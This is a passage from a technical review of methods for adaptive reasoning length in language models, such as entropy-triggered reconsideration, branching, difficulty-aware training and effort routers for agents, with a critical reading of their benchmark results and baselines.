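Sun states that the thresholds were 0.8 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm) and a probability of 0.6, but these do not match the rest of the paper. With the same probability threshold, entropy thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 both triggered a second pass on 76% of questions. Elsewhere Sun gives 1.3 nats and 0.4, which did trigger it on 61%. Accuracy was between 83.7% and 84.3% at all 16 settings tested, so the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

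The weak first pass matters more. DeepSeek-V3.2 initially scored only 14% on history and 16% on law, where random guessing would give 10%. GPT-4o, an older model, scores 70% on the history questions. The second pass raised DeepSeek-V3.2's scores to 75% and 66%, and these two subjects account for over a quarter of the total gain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a problem with how the model answered the first time.

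Models that were more accurate on the first pass gained much less. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning version, with second passes on 21% of questions, and from 76.4% to 77.3% for Qwen3-30B, with second passes on 57.5%. The trigger barely separated Qwen3-30B's right answers from its wrong ones, since its first answer was right on 73% of the questions it reconsidered and about 80% of the others. On MMLU, an easier test with four options, accuracy rose from 91.13% to 91.18%, a gain of about seven questions out of 14,042. Sun suggests that high entropy in strong models may reflect ambiguity in the question rather than an error the model could correct.

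### Branching where entropy peaks

Averaging entropy over a response hides where the uncertainty was. Scalena, Zotos and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, instead create new branches at individual uncertain tokens. Their software computes entropy from the 20 most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1:

$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_{t,i}\log p_{t,i}$$

The method then works as follows:

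1. The model starts with one chain of thought.
2. If $H_t$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, the chain splits in two. One branch continues with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely.
3. Below the threshold, the model samples the next token as usual.
4. Splitting ends when there are $M$ chains, usually 32, or when a chain has gone 1,000 tokens without a split.

The branches share everything before the split, so the model generates it only once. Scalena and colleagues tried entropy thresholds from 1.8 to 2.7, where 2 corresponds to about seven equally likely tokens if entropy is calculated with natural logarithms. They chose the threshold for each model using ten problems from MATH-500, and got the same value in 27 of 30 repetitions with other samples, some from different benchmarks.

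Evidence for the trigger comes from a test in which Qwen3-4B answered each question 32 times. The average height of the entropy peaks had a correlation of −0.55 with the share of right answers. Higher peaks therefore tend to occur on harder questions, but peak height accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the share of right answers.

A question with no peaks gets one chain instead of 32. A version called EAGER-adapt gives some of the saved chains to questions that reached the limit. The full version gives them to questions that no chain has answered correctly so far. This requires the answer key, so the full version suits reinforcement learning, where the answers are known, but not ordinary use.

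The table shows the percentage of questions that at least one chain answered correctly. The figures in brackets show the number of tokens used as a share of the number used by 32 independent chains. HMMT is a mathematics tournament held by Harvard and MIT.

| Model and benchmark | 32 independent chains | Branching only | EAGER-adapt | Full version, with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3B, AIME 2025 | 53% | 43% (36%) | 60% (54%) | 73% (54%) |
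| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 80% | 77% (47%) | 80% (53%) | 83% (41%) |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 50% | 43% (39%) | 57% (72%) | 60% (56%) |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | 75% | 79% (71%) | 79% (74%) | 81% (52%) |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 57% | 43% (33%) | 47% (46%) | 50% (46%) |

The savings are substantial, but the accuracy gains are less certain. The paper's headline gain of 37% is SmolLM's relative improvement from 53% to 73%, and SmolLM's ordinary samples often got stuck repeating the same words. DeepSeek 8B lost ten points on HMMT with EAGER-adapt. One right answer among many helps only a user who can recognise it. A user who can't might take a majority vote, and by that measure Qwen3-4B scored 70% on AIME 2025 both with 32 independent chains and with branching only, so branching saved tokens but did not improve accuracy.

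A model can use extra computation without producing extra text. *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) reruns the network's top layers at uncertain tokens before the model outputs a word. The entropy threshold for rerunning them is the 95th percentile from an ordinary run, capped at 2.5 nats. Counting only thinking tokens would miss this computation.

### Training a model to explore

Training can also teach a model to explore more on hard problems. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, do this for models that handle both images and text. (A method for agents has the same name.) They argue that the entropy of a single token is too noisy, because it can be high at a punctuation mark and low at a word such as "however" that begins an important change of direction. They therefore average it over a window of $w$ tokens:

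$$\frac{H_t + H_{t+1} + \dots + H_{t+w-1}}{w}$$

Suppose four successive tokens have entropies of 0.1, 2.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and another four have 1.5, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.7. With a threshold of 1.6, a single-token rule reacts to the isolated peak of 2.4. The window averages are 0.70 and 1.55, so the second passage is more uncertain overall. Windows of four to eight tokens were best at finding the points that mattered to the reasoning.

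During training, the model branches when the window average exceeds a threshold. To set it, Chen and colleagues take the 95th percentile of token entropy in each response and average these values over the batch. The reward then depends on $N$, the number of high-entropy tokens in a response:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - \mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}]\;\lambda_d\, g_d(N - N_d)$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a correct answer, and $N_d$ is the average number of high-entropy tokens at difficulty level $d$. When the answer is wrong, $g_d$ penalises too many of these tokens on an easy problem, too few on a hard one, and too many or too few on a medium one. Training also lets the model move further from its starting behaviour inside high-entropy windows.

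As published, the formula for the weight $\lambda_d$ always gives zero, so the penalty disappears. Its numerator is the batch average of $N$ minus the target $N_d$, but the paper defines $N_d$ as that same batch average. The experiments presumably used a different target, such as an average from earlier batches.

After this training, a 7B model gave longer responses on hard tests and shorter ones on easy tests. On AIME 2025, its responses grew from 17,895 tokens to 22,619 and accuracy rose from 55.0% to 61.7%. On GSM8K, they shrank from 332 tokens to 279 and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 95.7%. Ordinary GRPO accounts for some of the improvement. On four multimodal benchmarks, average accuracy was 50.7% before reinforcement learning, 53.4% with GRPO, 55.2% with the entropy reward added and 55.7% with the full method.

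*Taming the Thinker* (2026) penalises the most uncertain tokens in right answers and rewards them in wrong ones. If a share $a$ of the model's answers to a question are right, the number of tokens penalised in a right answer is proportional to $a$, and the number rewarded in a wrong answer is proportional to $1-a$. On a question that the model gets right 25% of the time, training therefore rewards three times as many tokens in a wrong answer as it penalises in a right answer of the same length. This encourages exploration on hard questions, including those the model cannot solve however long it reasons.

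### What high entropy indicates

High entropy can reflect a choice between two methods, a choice between two wordings, or a guess on a question beyond the model's ability. More thinking is likely to help only in the first case. Rush Hour is an example of the third. The 1.5B model solved almost none of the puzzles, and reconsidering the most uncertain attempts did not help.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, examined which tokens have high entropy when a 7B model reasons through MATH-500 problems. They took the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each chain of thought, and kept only passages where most tokens in a five-token window were in that 5%. The most common words in these passages were expressions of doubt, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems", and words that begin a check, such as "wait" and "check". Mathematical terms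 were much less common.

They then cut the chains at these points and made the model answer. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. So high entropy late in a chain often marks the start of another unnecessary check, which is a reason to stop. Earlier uncertainty seems to matter more, although the experiment removed all the reasoning after each cut, not just the uncertain tokens.

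Jiang and colleagues therefore train models to cut uncertain reasoning instead of extending it. When a correct answer is longer than the shortest correct answer to the same question, their method penalises the high-entropy tokens past that shortest length. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5B model's average output length fell from 6,467 tokens to 3,048, and its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%.

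The change in entropy may be more informative than its level. *ERR+* (2026) finds that entropy falls more sharply in chains of thought that lead to right answers than in those that lead to wrong ones. If entropy is briefly high and then falls sharply, the model may have settled a difficult choice and so not need to think longer.

### Uncertainty and expected improvement

Thinking longer improves the objective when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the token penalty. Uncertainty is not the same as expected gain, as this invented example shows. Each extension uses 2,000 tokens, which adds a penalty of 2 percentage points at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$.

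| Situation | Entropy | Chance of being right now | Chance after extension | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods give different answers | 1.0 bit | 50% | 85% | +33 points |
| The question is beyond the model, which guesses among four answers | 2.0 bits | 25% | 25% | −2 points |
| The model knows the answer but could word it in four ways | 2.0 bits | 95% | 95% | −2 points |
| The model has overlooked a condition and is confident in a wrong answer | 0.3 bits | 5% | 45% | +38 points |

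An entropy threshold of 1.5 bits extends thinking only in the two cases where it doesn't help, for a total net loss of 4 points. A threshold of 0.8 bits also extends thinking in the first case, which brings the total to a net gain of 29 points, but it still misses the last case, where longer thinking would help most. Extending thinking in all four cases would be better than using either threshold, with a total net gain of 67 points. Grouping answers by meaning would prevent differences in wording from being mistaken for uncertainty, but it would not help with the impossible question or the confident mistake.

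However, a second pass cannot always correct confident mistakes. In Sun's main test, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered about 510 questions wrongly without triggering a second pass. Reconsidering every question would have added only about 39 right answers overall, so relying on entropy lost few right answers here.

Developers can measure the expected improvement by giving a sample of questions a second pass and recording the average gain at each level of entropy. If a second pass takes 1,000 tokens, the mathematics results of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro imply that the 1.5B model should reconsider every answer when $\lambda$ is below about $5.8 \times 10^{-5}$, only the uncertain fifth when $\lambda$ is between that value and $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, and none when it is higher. Llama 3.1-8B should not reconsider every answer even when $\lambda = 0$, because doing so lowers its average accuracy. These averages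 don't distinguish between questions with similar entropy. The forecasts in *Re-FORC* come closer to what the objective requires, because they estimate the gain from further thinking for each question.

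## What the benchmark results show

Papers on adaptive thinking tend to report results such as "half the tokens at equal accuracy". The baseline is usually the same model with no limit on its thinking, which is easy to beat because reasoning models overthink. The accuracy comparison also has a margin of error. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the models' errors are independent, so a method that ties with the baseline could still be up to five points less accurate. The margin is smaller if both models tend to miss the same questions, and much larger on the 30 problems of AIME.

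### The accuracy–length curve and three baselines

A fairer comparison plots accuracy against the average number of tokens. Each setting of a method gives one point, and the points form its accuracy–length curve. Kim and colleagues, for example, varied how confident a 1.5B model had to be before it skipped thinking. When they lowered the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70, the model skipped thinking on another 93 MATH-500 questions, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.2%, or eight fewer correct answers. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number, the Anytime Index, to measure how effectively solutions improve as reasoning tokens increase.

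Three baselines belong on the same plot:

- **Always think.** The model thinks on every question for as long as it likes.
- **A tuned fixed budget.** Every question gets the same limit, chosen beforehand on other questions. This measures how much one can save by shortening everything.
- **Random thinking.** The model thinks on a random share of the questions. This measures how much one can save without knowing which questions are hard.

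A fixed budget can be hard to beat, as it was for EntroCut's 7B model on AIME 2025.

The random baseline needs no experiment. Suppose a model has accuracy $a_N$ with $n_N$ tokens when it never thinks, and $a_T$ with $n_T$ tokens when it always does. Thinking on a random share $p$ of questions gives

$$a = a_N + p\,(a_T - a_N), \qquad n = n_N + p\,(n_T - n_N)$$

which is a straight line between the two points. For the 1.5B model that Zhang and colleagues trained with AdaptThink, the original model scored 67.2% on MATH-500 with 658 tokens and 80.6% with 4,887. AdaptThink used 1,782 tokens. To match that, a random rule would think on $(1{,}782 - 658)/(4{,}887 - 658) = 26.6\%$ of the questions, for an accuracy of $67.2 + 0.266 \times 13.4 = 70.8\%$. AdaptThink scored 82.0%.

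The gap is similar at other values of $\delta$, the bonus for skipping thinking. Each row is a separately trained model.

| δ | Tokens | AdaptThink | Random thinking at the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,511 | 86.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 2,473 | 82.4% | 73.0% |
| 0.02 | 2,337 | 83.4% | 72.5% |
| 0.05 | 1,782 | 82.0% | 70.8% |
| 0.1 | 1,272 | 78.2% | 69.1% |

The first two models differ by 3.6 points at almost the same length, so small differences between methods mean little here. Zhang and colleagues also trained models with other methods on the same problems. DAST, which always thinks, scored 83.0% with 2,428 tokens, about the same as AdaptThink at that length. AdaptThink's main advantage over DAST is therefore that it can give shorter responses.

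### Better choices or better answers

The 11-point gap may reflect both better choices of mode and better answers, because the random baseline uses the original model's answers. Researchers could separate the two effects by forcing the trained model to answer every question in each mode and drawing the baseline between those two results. Zhang and colleagues compare AdaptThink only with the original model's modes.

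The GSM8K results show that the model's answers without thinking improved. The adaptive 7B model skipped thinking on 99.6% of the questions and scored 91.0%, while the original model scored 85.1% without thinking. Even if thinking had corrected a wrong answer on every remaining question, choosing better when to think would have raised the original model's score to only 85.5%.

Choosing when to think can still be valuable by itself. Xu and colleagues tested RouteLLM, a separate router that sends each question to either a thinking model or a no-think model and leaves their answers unchanged. Their 7B models scored 75.1% on MATH-500 without thinking (1,890 tokens) and 90.6% with it (8,309 tokens). RouteLLM scored 88.2% with 3,121 tokens. If it chose between these same two models, that is ten points above the 78.1% expected from choosing at random with the same number of tokens. On AIME 2024,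 RouteLLM scored 55.3%, compared with 53.4% for random choice, a difference of less than one problem.

*AdaCtrl* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the forced-mode test. Its models begin each answer with an "Easy" or "Hard" tag, followed by short or long reasoning, and a user can supply the tag instead. The table's cells give accuracy, then the number of tokens, except in the last column, which applies the formula for random thinking to these results.

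| Model and benchmark | Always "Easy" | Always "Hard" | Model chooses | Random choice, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.8%, 314 | 92.6%, 2,058 | 91.0%, 349 | 90.8% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 70.8%, 653 | 71.2%, 5,960 | 74.0%, 3,196 | 71.0% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 10.0%, 896 | 22.1%, 16,115 | 19.2%, 15,749 | 21.8% |
| 14B, MATH-500 | 75.4%, 578 | 74.4%, 5,321 | 79.2%, 3,210 | 74.8% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 11.3%, 985 | 26.3%, 14,564 | 25.8%, 14,477 | 26.2% |

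The models' choices beat random ones by three to four points on MATH-500 and not at all on AIME. On GSM8K and AIME the choices barely varied, since the 7B model tagged over 99% of GSM8K questions as easy and over 98% of AIME 2025 problems as hard. Even the MATH-500 advantage may be overstated, because the model has had little training in reasoning at length on questions it tags as easy, so forcing it to do so may understate how well its fixed modes could perform.

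*Learning When to Think: Adaptive Reasoning for Test-Time Compute Allocation* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) avoids that problem by training a separate model for each mode. The main 1.5B model chooses between answering quickly, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. The comparison models learned from the same data, but each always used one mode. On MATH-500, the main model used 2,811 tokens, 41% fewer than the original 4,796, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. A line drawn through the single-mode models' results reaches the same accuracy at about 3,570 tokens, 27% more than the main model used. Against that line, choosing the mode saves 21%, about half of the 41% saving. The saving against the line was 44% on GSM8K, and there was no clear advantage on AIME.

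An earlier attempt by Kassenaar and colleagues failed on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and using more tokens did not solve the remaining puzzles. Choosing between modes therefore brought no benefit, and the model soon used only one.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) reports token counts by mode for several methods trained from the same 1.5B model, so a reader can see whether a method saves tokens by skipping thinking or by giving shorter answers within a mode.

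### Larger models and other subjects

Most of these studies train models of 1.5B to 7B parameters on mathematics alone, a limitation that both Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Strong models also have little room to improve on GSM8K and MATH-500. The largest Qwen3 model answers only 34 more MATH-500 problems correctly with thinking than without it.

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of six models, from 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. One strategy that needs no training prompts the model to judge the question's difficulty and choose how much to think. Another asks the model to classify the question in one call and answer it in a second. The table gives average accuracy, then tokens.

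 Each "Random" column gives the accuracy of random thinking at the length of the strategy to its left.

| Model | Least thinking | Most thinking | Prompt | Random | Separate check | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5%, 800 | 36.4%, 19,700 | 32.9%, 4,000 | 26.5% | 29.2%, 9,100 | 29.7% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 27.0%, 915 | 51.5%, 13,500 | 46.3%, 8,200 | 41.2% | 39.2%, 7,400 | 39.6% |
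| Kimi-K2.5, 1.1T | 72.3%, 2,400 | 73.9%, 8,900 | 80.8%, 7,400 | 73.5% | 77.8%, 7,400 | 73.5% |

The separate check was no better than chance for two of the three models. The prompt did better on all three, but it may also have improved the answers themselves. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it raised accuracy from 67.4% to 74.7% at almost the same length as always thinking, so thinking less cannot explain that gain.

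For Qwen3.5-9B, always thinking is the wrong baseline. The model did better without thinking on MATH-500 (86.8% against 85.0%) and on both programming tests, including 35.9% against 21.6% on LiveCodeBench. Averaged over all five benchmarks, it was 1.5 points more accurate without thinking and used a third of the tokens. Ning and colleagues describe the prompt as a "win-win" because it beat always thinking on both accuracy and length. Compared with never thinking, it gained 5.2 points but used 12,400 tokens instead of 5,500, which is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below about $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$. (The published averages for this model are ten points below the mean of its five scores for every method, but the differences between methods are unaffected.)

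Training the separate check with GRPO reduced its token use by 65%, to about 5,000. The model uses roughly that many when it never thinks, so the saving is weak evidence of better choices about when to think. Ning and colleagues also re-ran AdaptThink and another routing method on Qwen3.5-9B. The two methods saved 18% to 21% of tokens, about half of what AdaptThink saved in its original tests on a 7B model.

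### Testing overthinking and underthinking together

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines easy and hard questions to detect both wasted thinking on the easy ones and too little thinking on the hard ones. A benchmark with only one kind of question would miss one of these problems.

The easy half has 1,327 general questions from 72 fields and 133 simple problems from MATH. A language model wrote the general questions and their answers, then answered each question eight more times. The researchers kept a question only if all eight answers matched. The hard half has 550 puzzles of 11 kinds and 60 competition problems. The researchers chose kinds of puzzle on which a 1.7B model with thinking beat a 235B model without it by more than ten points.

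On the easy half, a right answer with $n$ thinking tokens scores $\max(0,\, 1 - n/1000)$, so 300 tokens earn 0.7 and 1,000 or more earn nothing. The hard half uses plain accuracy. If $O$ and $U$ are the two averages, the overall score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,O\,U}{O + U}$$

which is low if either half is low. Only tokens inside the thinking block count, so a model that reasons in the answer section pays no penalty.

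None of the 33 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did well on both halves. With thinking, the largest Qwen3 model answered 98.3% of the easy questions correctly. But it averaged 1,632 thinking tokens on them, and its score for that half was only 14.6. Its overall score was 23.2 with thinking and 31.7 without. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score, 71.1.

Methods for shortening reasoning often reduced thinking on the easy half of the benchmark but lowered accuracy on the hard half. L1 cut Qwen3-8B's thinking on the easy questions by 45%, but accuracy on the hard half fell from 47.7% to 34.6%. Accuracy on the hard half fell in five of the six combinations of model and method. The exception was AdaptThink, which raised a 7B model's overall score from 24.5 to 38.3 and its accuracy on the hard half slightly, from 23.6% to 25.4%. AdaptThink reduced thinking on the easy half by 82% overall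 but by only 37% on non-mathematical questions, which is consistent with its training on mathematics alone.

Choosing between modes at random also raises the overall score. Averaged over the Qwen3 models, always thinking scores 24.3 and never thinking scores 23.7. Thinking on a random half of the questions would give about 55.8 on the easy half and 29.8 on the hard half, for an overall score of about 39. A trained router scored 46.9, so most of its improvement over a single mode was possible without judging difficulty. A perfect router would have scored 61.2.

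The models' own variation in thinking length depends partly on superficial features of the question. Adding irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions increased thinking by about 42 tokens per option, although the questions were no harder in substance.

### An average that hides a loss

In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose among given options and state a probability for each. Their AutoThink models (unrelated to Tu and colleagues' method of the same name) think only if no option reaches a probability of 90% at first reading. Reinforcement learning then penalises every thinking token beyond a budget.

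The models were tested on 2,986 held-out examples like those in training, and on DecisionPivot, a set of 7,800 computational decisions. Most of the decisions come in pairs that differ in one detail that changes the answer. For example, one request might be to export 90 records and the other to export 110, under a policy with an exception for exports below 100. A model gets credit for a pair only if it decides both correctly. The table shows results for the 4B model.

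| Training | Held-out accuracy | Tokens per held-out example | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.35% | 1,140 | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 tokens | 74.58% | 511 | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 tokens | 74.28% | 677 | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 tokens | 74.82% | 722 | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 74.48% | 1,186 | 61.7% |

The 512-token budget lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on the decision pairs, which depend much more on thinking than the held-out examples do. Scoring pairs magnifies the loss somewhat. If the two decisions in a pair were independent, the drop would correspond to about five points on single decisions. On the held-out examples, the same budget halved the thinking with no apparent loss of accuracy, but thinking had raised accuracy there by only about two points, so there was little to lose by cutting it.

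Accuracy fell mostly on decisions that had previously taken long reasoning. With the 2,048-token budget, it fell by 5.9 points on decisions that had taken 2,048 to 4,095 thinking tokens, and rose by 2.5 points on those that had taken fewer than 512. Shortening the reasoning can also improve accuracy. The 9B model had often run to its limit without finishing, and training with the 3,072-token budget raised its pair accuracy from 53.3% to 59.9%.

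### Tokens, delay and money

Using fewer tokens may not reduce time or cost by the same proportion. Trial answers are one reason, as the timing tests of DEER and Dynasor-CoT showed.

A count of output tokens leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt. When a StartLux model is uncertain, it processes the prompt again with thinking enabled. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, the second reading costs as much as 2,000 output tokens, unless a cache holds the result. That is nearly three times the 4B model's average of 722 thinking tokens. *MixReasoning* (2025), which switches between concise and detailed reasoning within one answer, requires the model to reprocess only a few tokens at each switch, and the paper describes this overhead as negligible. A separate router such as RouteLLM requires keeping two models running.

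Second attempts can cancel the saving from skipping thinking. Ning and colleagues tested a strategy that starts without thinking and switches to it when entropy is high. With this strategy, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 21,200 tokens, compared with 16,400 when it always thought.

Token use and delay also don't always change together. Eight chains of thought running in parallel use about eight times the tokens of one, but the user waits only for the longest. Or suppose a program sends eight questions together and needs all the answers before it can continue. Seven take 2,000 tokens each and one takes 8,000. If an adaptive method cuts the seven to 500 tokens each, the total falls by 48%, from 22,000 to 11,500. The program still waits for the 8,000-token answer, so the delay hardly changes.

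## When the steps of a task differ

In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, one task is to find a thermometer and measure the temperature of an unknown substance. Before moving, the agent has to decide which rooms to search and in what order. If the workshop has no thermometer, it has to revise the plan. But once it has opened the bathroom door, the obvious next action is to walk through, and reasoning about it wastes tokens. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use this task in *Think Fast and Slow* to argue that an agent should decide how deeply to think at each step.

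Tasks like this make three of the homogeneity assumptions less plausible: that a task has one difficulty, that software can extract and check an answer at any point, and that a threshold means the same thing for every input.

### Four depths of thinking

CogRouter, a method by Yang and colleagues, trains a model to write a level from 1 to 4 at the start of each step, followed by its thinking and then its action.

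- At level 1, the model writes only a stock sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."
- At level 2, it describes the current state and the available actions.
- At level 3, it also states the goal and reflects on how well its recent actions worked.
- At level 4, it also assesses the likely effect of each candidate action.

Level 4, the deepest level, amounts to filling in a form with six headings, and the whole response is limited to 1,024 tokens. It is therefore much shallower than the thinking of a typical reasoning model.

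Training begins with examples from GPT-4o, which completes tasks from ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, and records only its actions. The researchers then pick a level at random for each step, and GPT-4o writes thinking of that depth to lead to the recorded action, so each level gets about a quarter of the examples. When GPT-4o chose the levels itself, the trained model learned the same bias and still used level 3 on 92.1% of ALFWorld steps after reinforcement learning.

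In the reinforcement learning stage, a trajectory earns 1 if the task succeeds and every step has the right format, and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage $A$ for each trajectory. For every step of a successful trajectory, CogRouter keeps the action $a$ fixed and generates a version of the thinking at each of the four levels. It then measures how well each version predicts the action:

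$$C_k = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{n=1}^{|a|}\log \pi(a_n \mid \text{history},\ \text{thinking at level } k,\ a_{<n})$$

This is the average log-probability of the action's tokens. If $z_k$ is the distance of $C_k$ from the mean of the four scores, in standard deviations, level $k$ gets the advantage

$$A_k = \frac{e^{2z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{2z_j}}\,A$$

Suppose the action is to walk through the open bathroom door, and the four scores are −0.05, −0.10, −0.40 and −0.45. Level 1 then gets about 63% of the advantage, level 2 about 36%, and the other two together about 2%. Training makes level 1 more likely in similar situations.

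Only the relative sizes of the gaps matter, because the scores are divided by their standard deviation. Scores of −0.005, −0.010, −0.040 and −0.045 produce exactly the same shares, even though the action is nearly certain at every level. On routine steps, small accidental differences can therefore decide which level gets the credit.

The prompts for the alternative versions also include the action that the thinking should lead to. The score therefore measures how well a rationale supports a known action, which is not quite the same as whether the model would have found that action by thinking at that depth.

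Failed trajectories keep their original thinking and their full negative advantage. When Yang and colleagues also weighted failures by confidence, confident steps received the heaviest penalties. The model learned to avoid these penalties by using level 1 on 83.1% of ALFWorld steps, and its success rate was 83.0% instead of 92.5%.

Using entropy instead of the action's log-probability as the confidence score reduced success to 79.0% on ALFWorld and from 72.0% to 70.0% on ScienceWorld. Entropy can be low even when the model favours a different action from the one that worked.

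### Why ordinary GRPO chose the deepest level

Starting from the same balanced examples, a 7B model trained with ordinary GRPO came to use level 4 on 76.8% of ALFWorld steps. Yang and colleagues say this happened because GRPO gives every step in a trajectory the same credit and deeper thinking tends to accompany success.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and deep thinking helps only with the opening plan, where it raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. If the model plans deeply half the time, it succeeds in 60% of trajectories, and each success has an advantage of about +0.82. GRPO applies that advantage to all 20 choices of thinking level, so any deep thinking in the other 19 steps gets as much credit as deep thinking about the plan, even though it made no difference.

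Equal credit does not fully explain why the drift goes in one direction. If the model chose levels independently at each step, deep thinking about doors would occur as often in failures as in successes, and the credit would cancel over many trajectories. Two other features probably explain the direction. The model uses the same weights to choose the level at every step, so learning to plan deeply at the start also makes deep thinking more likely elsewhere. The reward also has no token penalty, so nothing discourages deep thinking on steps where it is useless.

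GiGPO's results support this. GiGPO gives each step separate credit by comparing actions taken from the same state in different trajectories. It still used level 4 on 76.6% of ALFWorld steps and over 90% of ScienceWorld steps.

CogRouter has no token penalty either. It avoids the collapse because it compares the four levels directly at each step. On ALFWorld, it used level 1 on 55.0% of steps and level 4 on 12.3%. On ScienceWorld, its use of level 1 rose from 48.5% at the start to 94.8% at the end, while its use of level 4 fell from 21.9% of opening steps.

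### Results on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

Yang and colleagues tested two small models on 200 tasks from each benchmark. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of output tokens per task.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | Llama 3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Llama 3.1-8B, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | 81.5%, 1,372 | 44.5%, 1,314 | 79.5%, 1,607 | 45.5%, 1,667 |
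| GRPO | 83.5%, 4,995 | 53.0%, 3,740 | 84.0%, 3,941 | 50.5%, 5,758 |
| GiGPO | 88.0%, 2,956 | 47.0%, 4,603 | 89.5%, 6,112 | 64.0%, 4,651 |
| CogRouter | 92.5%, 1,739 | 72.0%, 1,543 | 91.5%, 812 | 70.5%, 964 |

OpenAI's o3, without training on these tasks, scored 74.0% on ALFWorld and 54.0% on ScienceWorld. CogRouter's small lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld could be chance, but the 7B model's 19-point lead over GRPO on ScienceWorld is too large to be.

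The comparison with AdaptThink tests the assumption that difficulty is the same throughout a task. Yang and colleagues adapted AdaptThink to agents by adding a bonus of 0.05 times the share of steps without thinking. Skipping thinking therefore earns the same bonus whether the agent is planning a search or opening a door. With the 7B model, AdaptThink used 18% fewer tokens than CogRouter on average, but its success rate was 19 percentage points lower.

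Some of that gap comes from extra practice at the actions that worked, because CogRouter trains on four versions of every successful step. Training the 7B model also took 1.4 times as long as with GRPO. To separate the effect of this practice from that of choosing the depth well, one could force the trained model to use a single level throughout, as the forced-mode test of AdaCtrl did for single questions.

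### Ares: finding the least effort that suffices

*ARES: Adaptive Reasoning Effort Selection for Efficient LLM Agents* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small separate model, the router, to set the agent's effort level before each step. The agent's own weights stay fixed, whereas CogRouter changes them. (This is not the ARES of Chen and colleagues.) The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with low, medium and high effort levels.

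Using low effort at every step is a poor way to save tokens. On the retail half of TAU-Bench, where an agent uses database tools to handle requests from a simulated customer, gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 54.8% of tasks at high effort but only 35.0% at low effort.

To train a router, one needs to know how much effort each step requires. Trying every combination is impractical, because a 14-step task with three levels has about 4.8 million of them. Ares fixes the actions instead and tests one step at a time:

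1. The researchers take a successful trajectory as the reference. Where they generate their own, they run the agent at high effort several times and keep the successful trajectory with the fewest steps.
2. At each step, they give the agent the reference history and sample its next action three times at each effort level.
3. They label the step with the lowest level that reliably reproduces the reference action.
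4. GPT-5 writes a short rationale for each label.

For 14 steps, this takes 126 samples. On the TAU-Bench training data, about 57% of the labels were low, 14% medium and 28% high.

The router is Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned to write the rationale and then the effort level. Without the rationales, accuracy on the retail tasks fell from 54.8% to 51.3%. At every step, the router reads the history and writes a rationale of up to five sentences, and this computation reduces the saving.

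Yang, Hou and colleagues argue that changing a model's effort level is cheaper than switching between models, because the agent can reuse its cache of the conversation. But on many Claude models, changing the effort level invalidates the cache, so the argument does not hold for them.

### Reinforcement learning for the router

Labelling one step at a time assumes that all the earlier steps went as they did in the reference. The router never practises recovering from its own bad choices. A reinforcement learning stage therefore lets it choose the effort for whole tasks, with this reward for a successful trajectory of $T$ steps:

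$$R = 5 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(e_t)$$

The penalty $c$ is 0.2 for low effort, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. A failed attempt earns no reward, however little effort it used. A badly formatted output ends the attempt and loses a point.

The reward for a success is 4.8 when every step uses low effort and 4.0 when every step uses high effort. Low effort therefore has the higher expected reward whenever it succeeds more than five-sixths as often as high effort. On the retail tasks it succeeds only 64% as often, and the expected reward is 1.68 at low effort, 2.13 at medium and 2.19 at high. Under these rewards, medium effort is almost as good as high effort and uses about a seventh as many tokens.

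The penalties differ much less than the reasoning lengths do. High effort has five times the penalty of low effort, but on the retail tasks it used about 42 times as many reasoning tokens per step.

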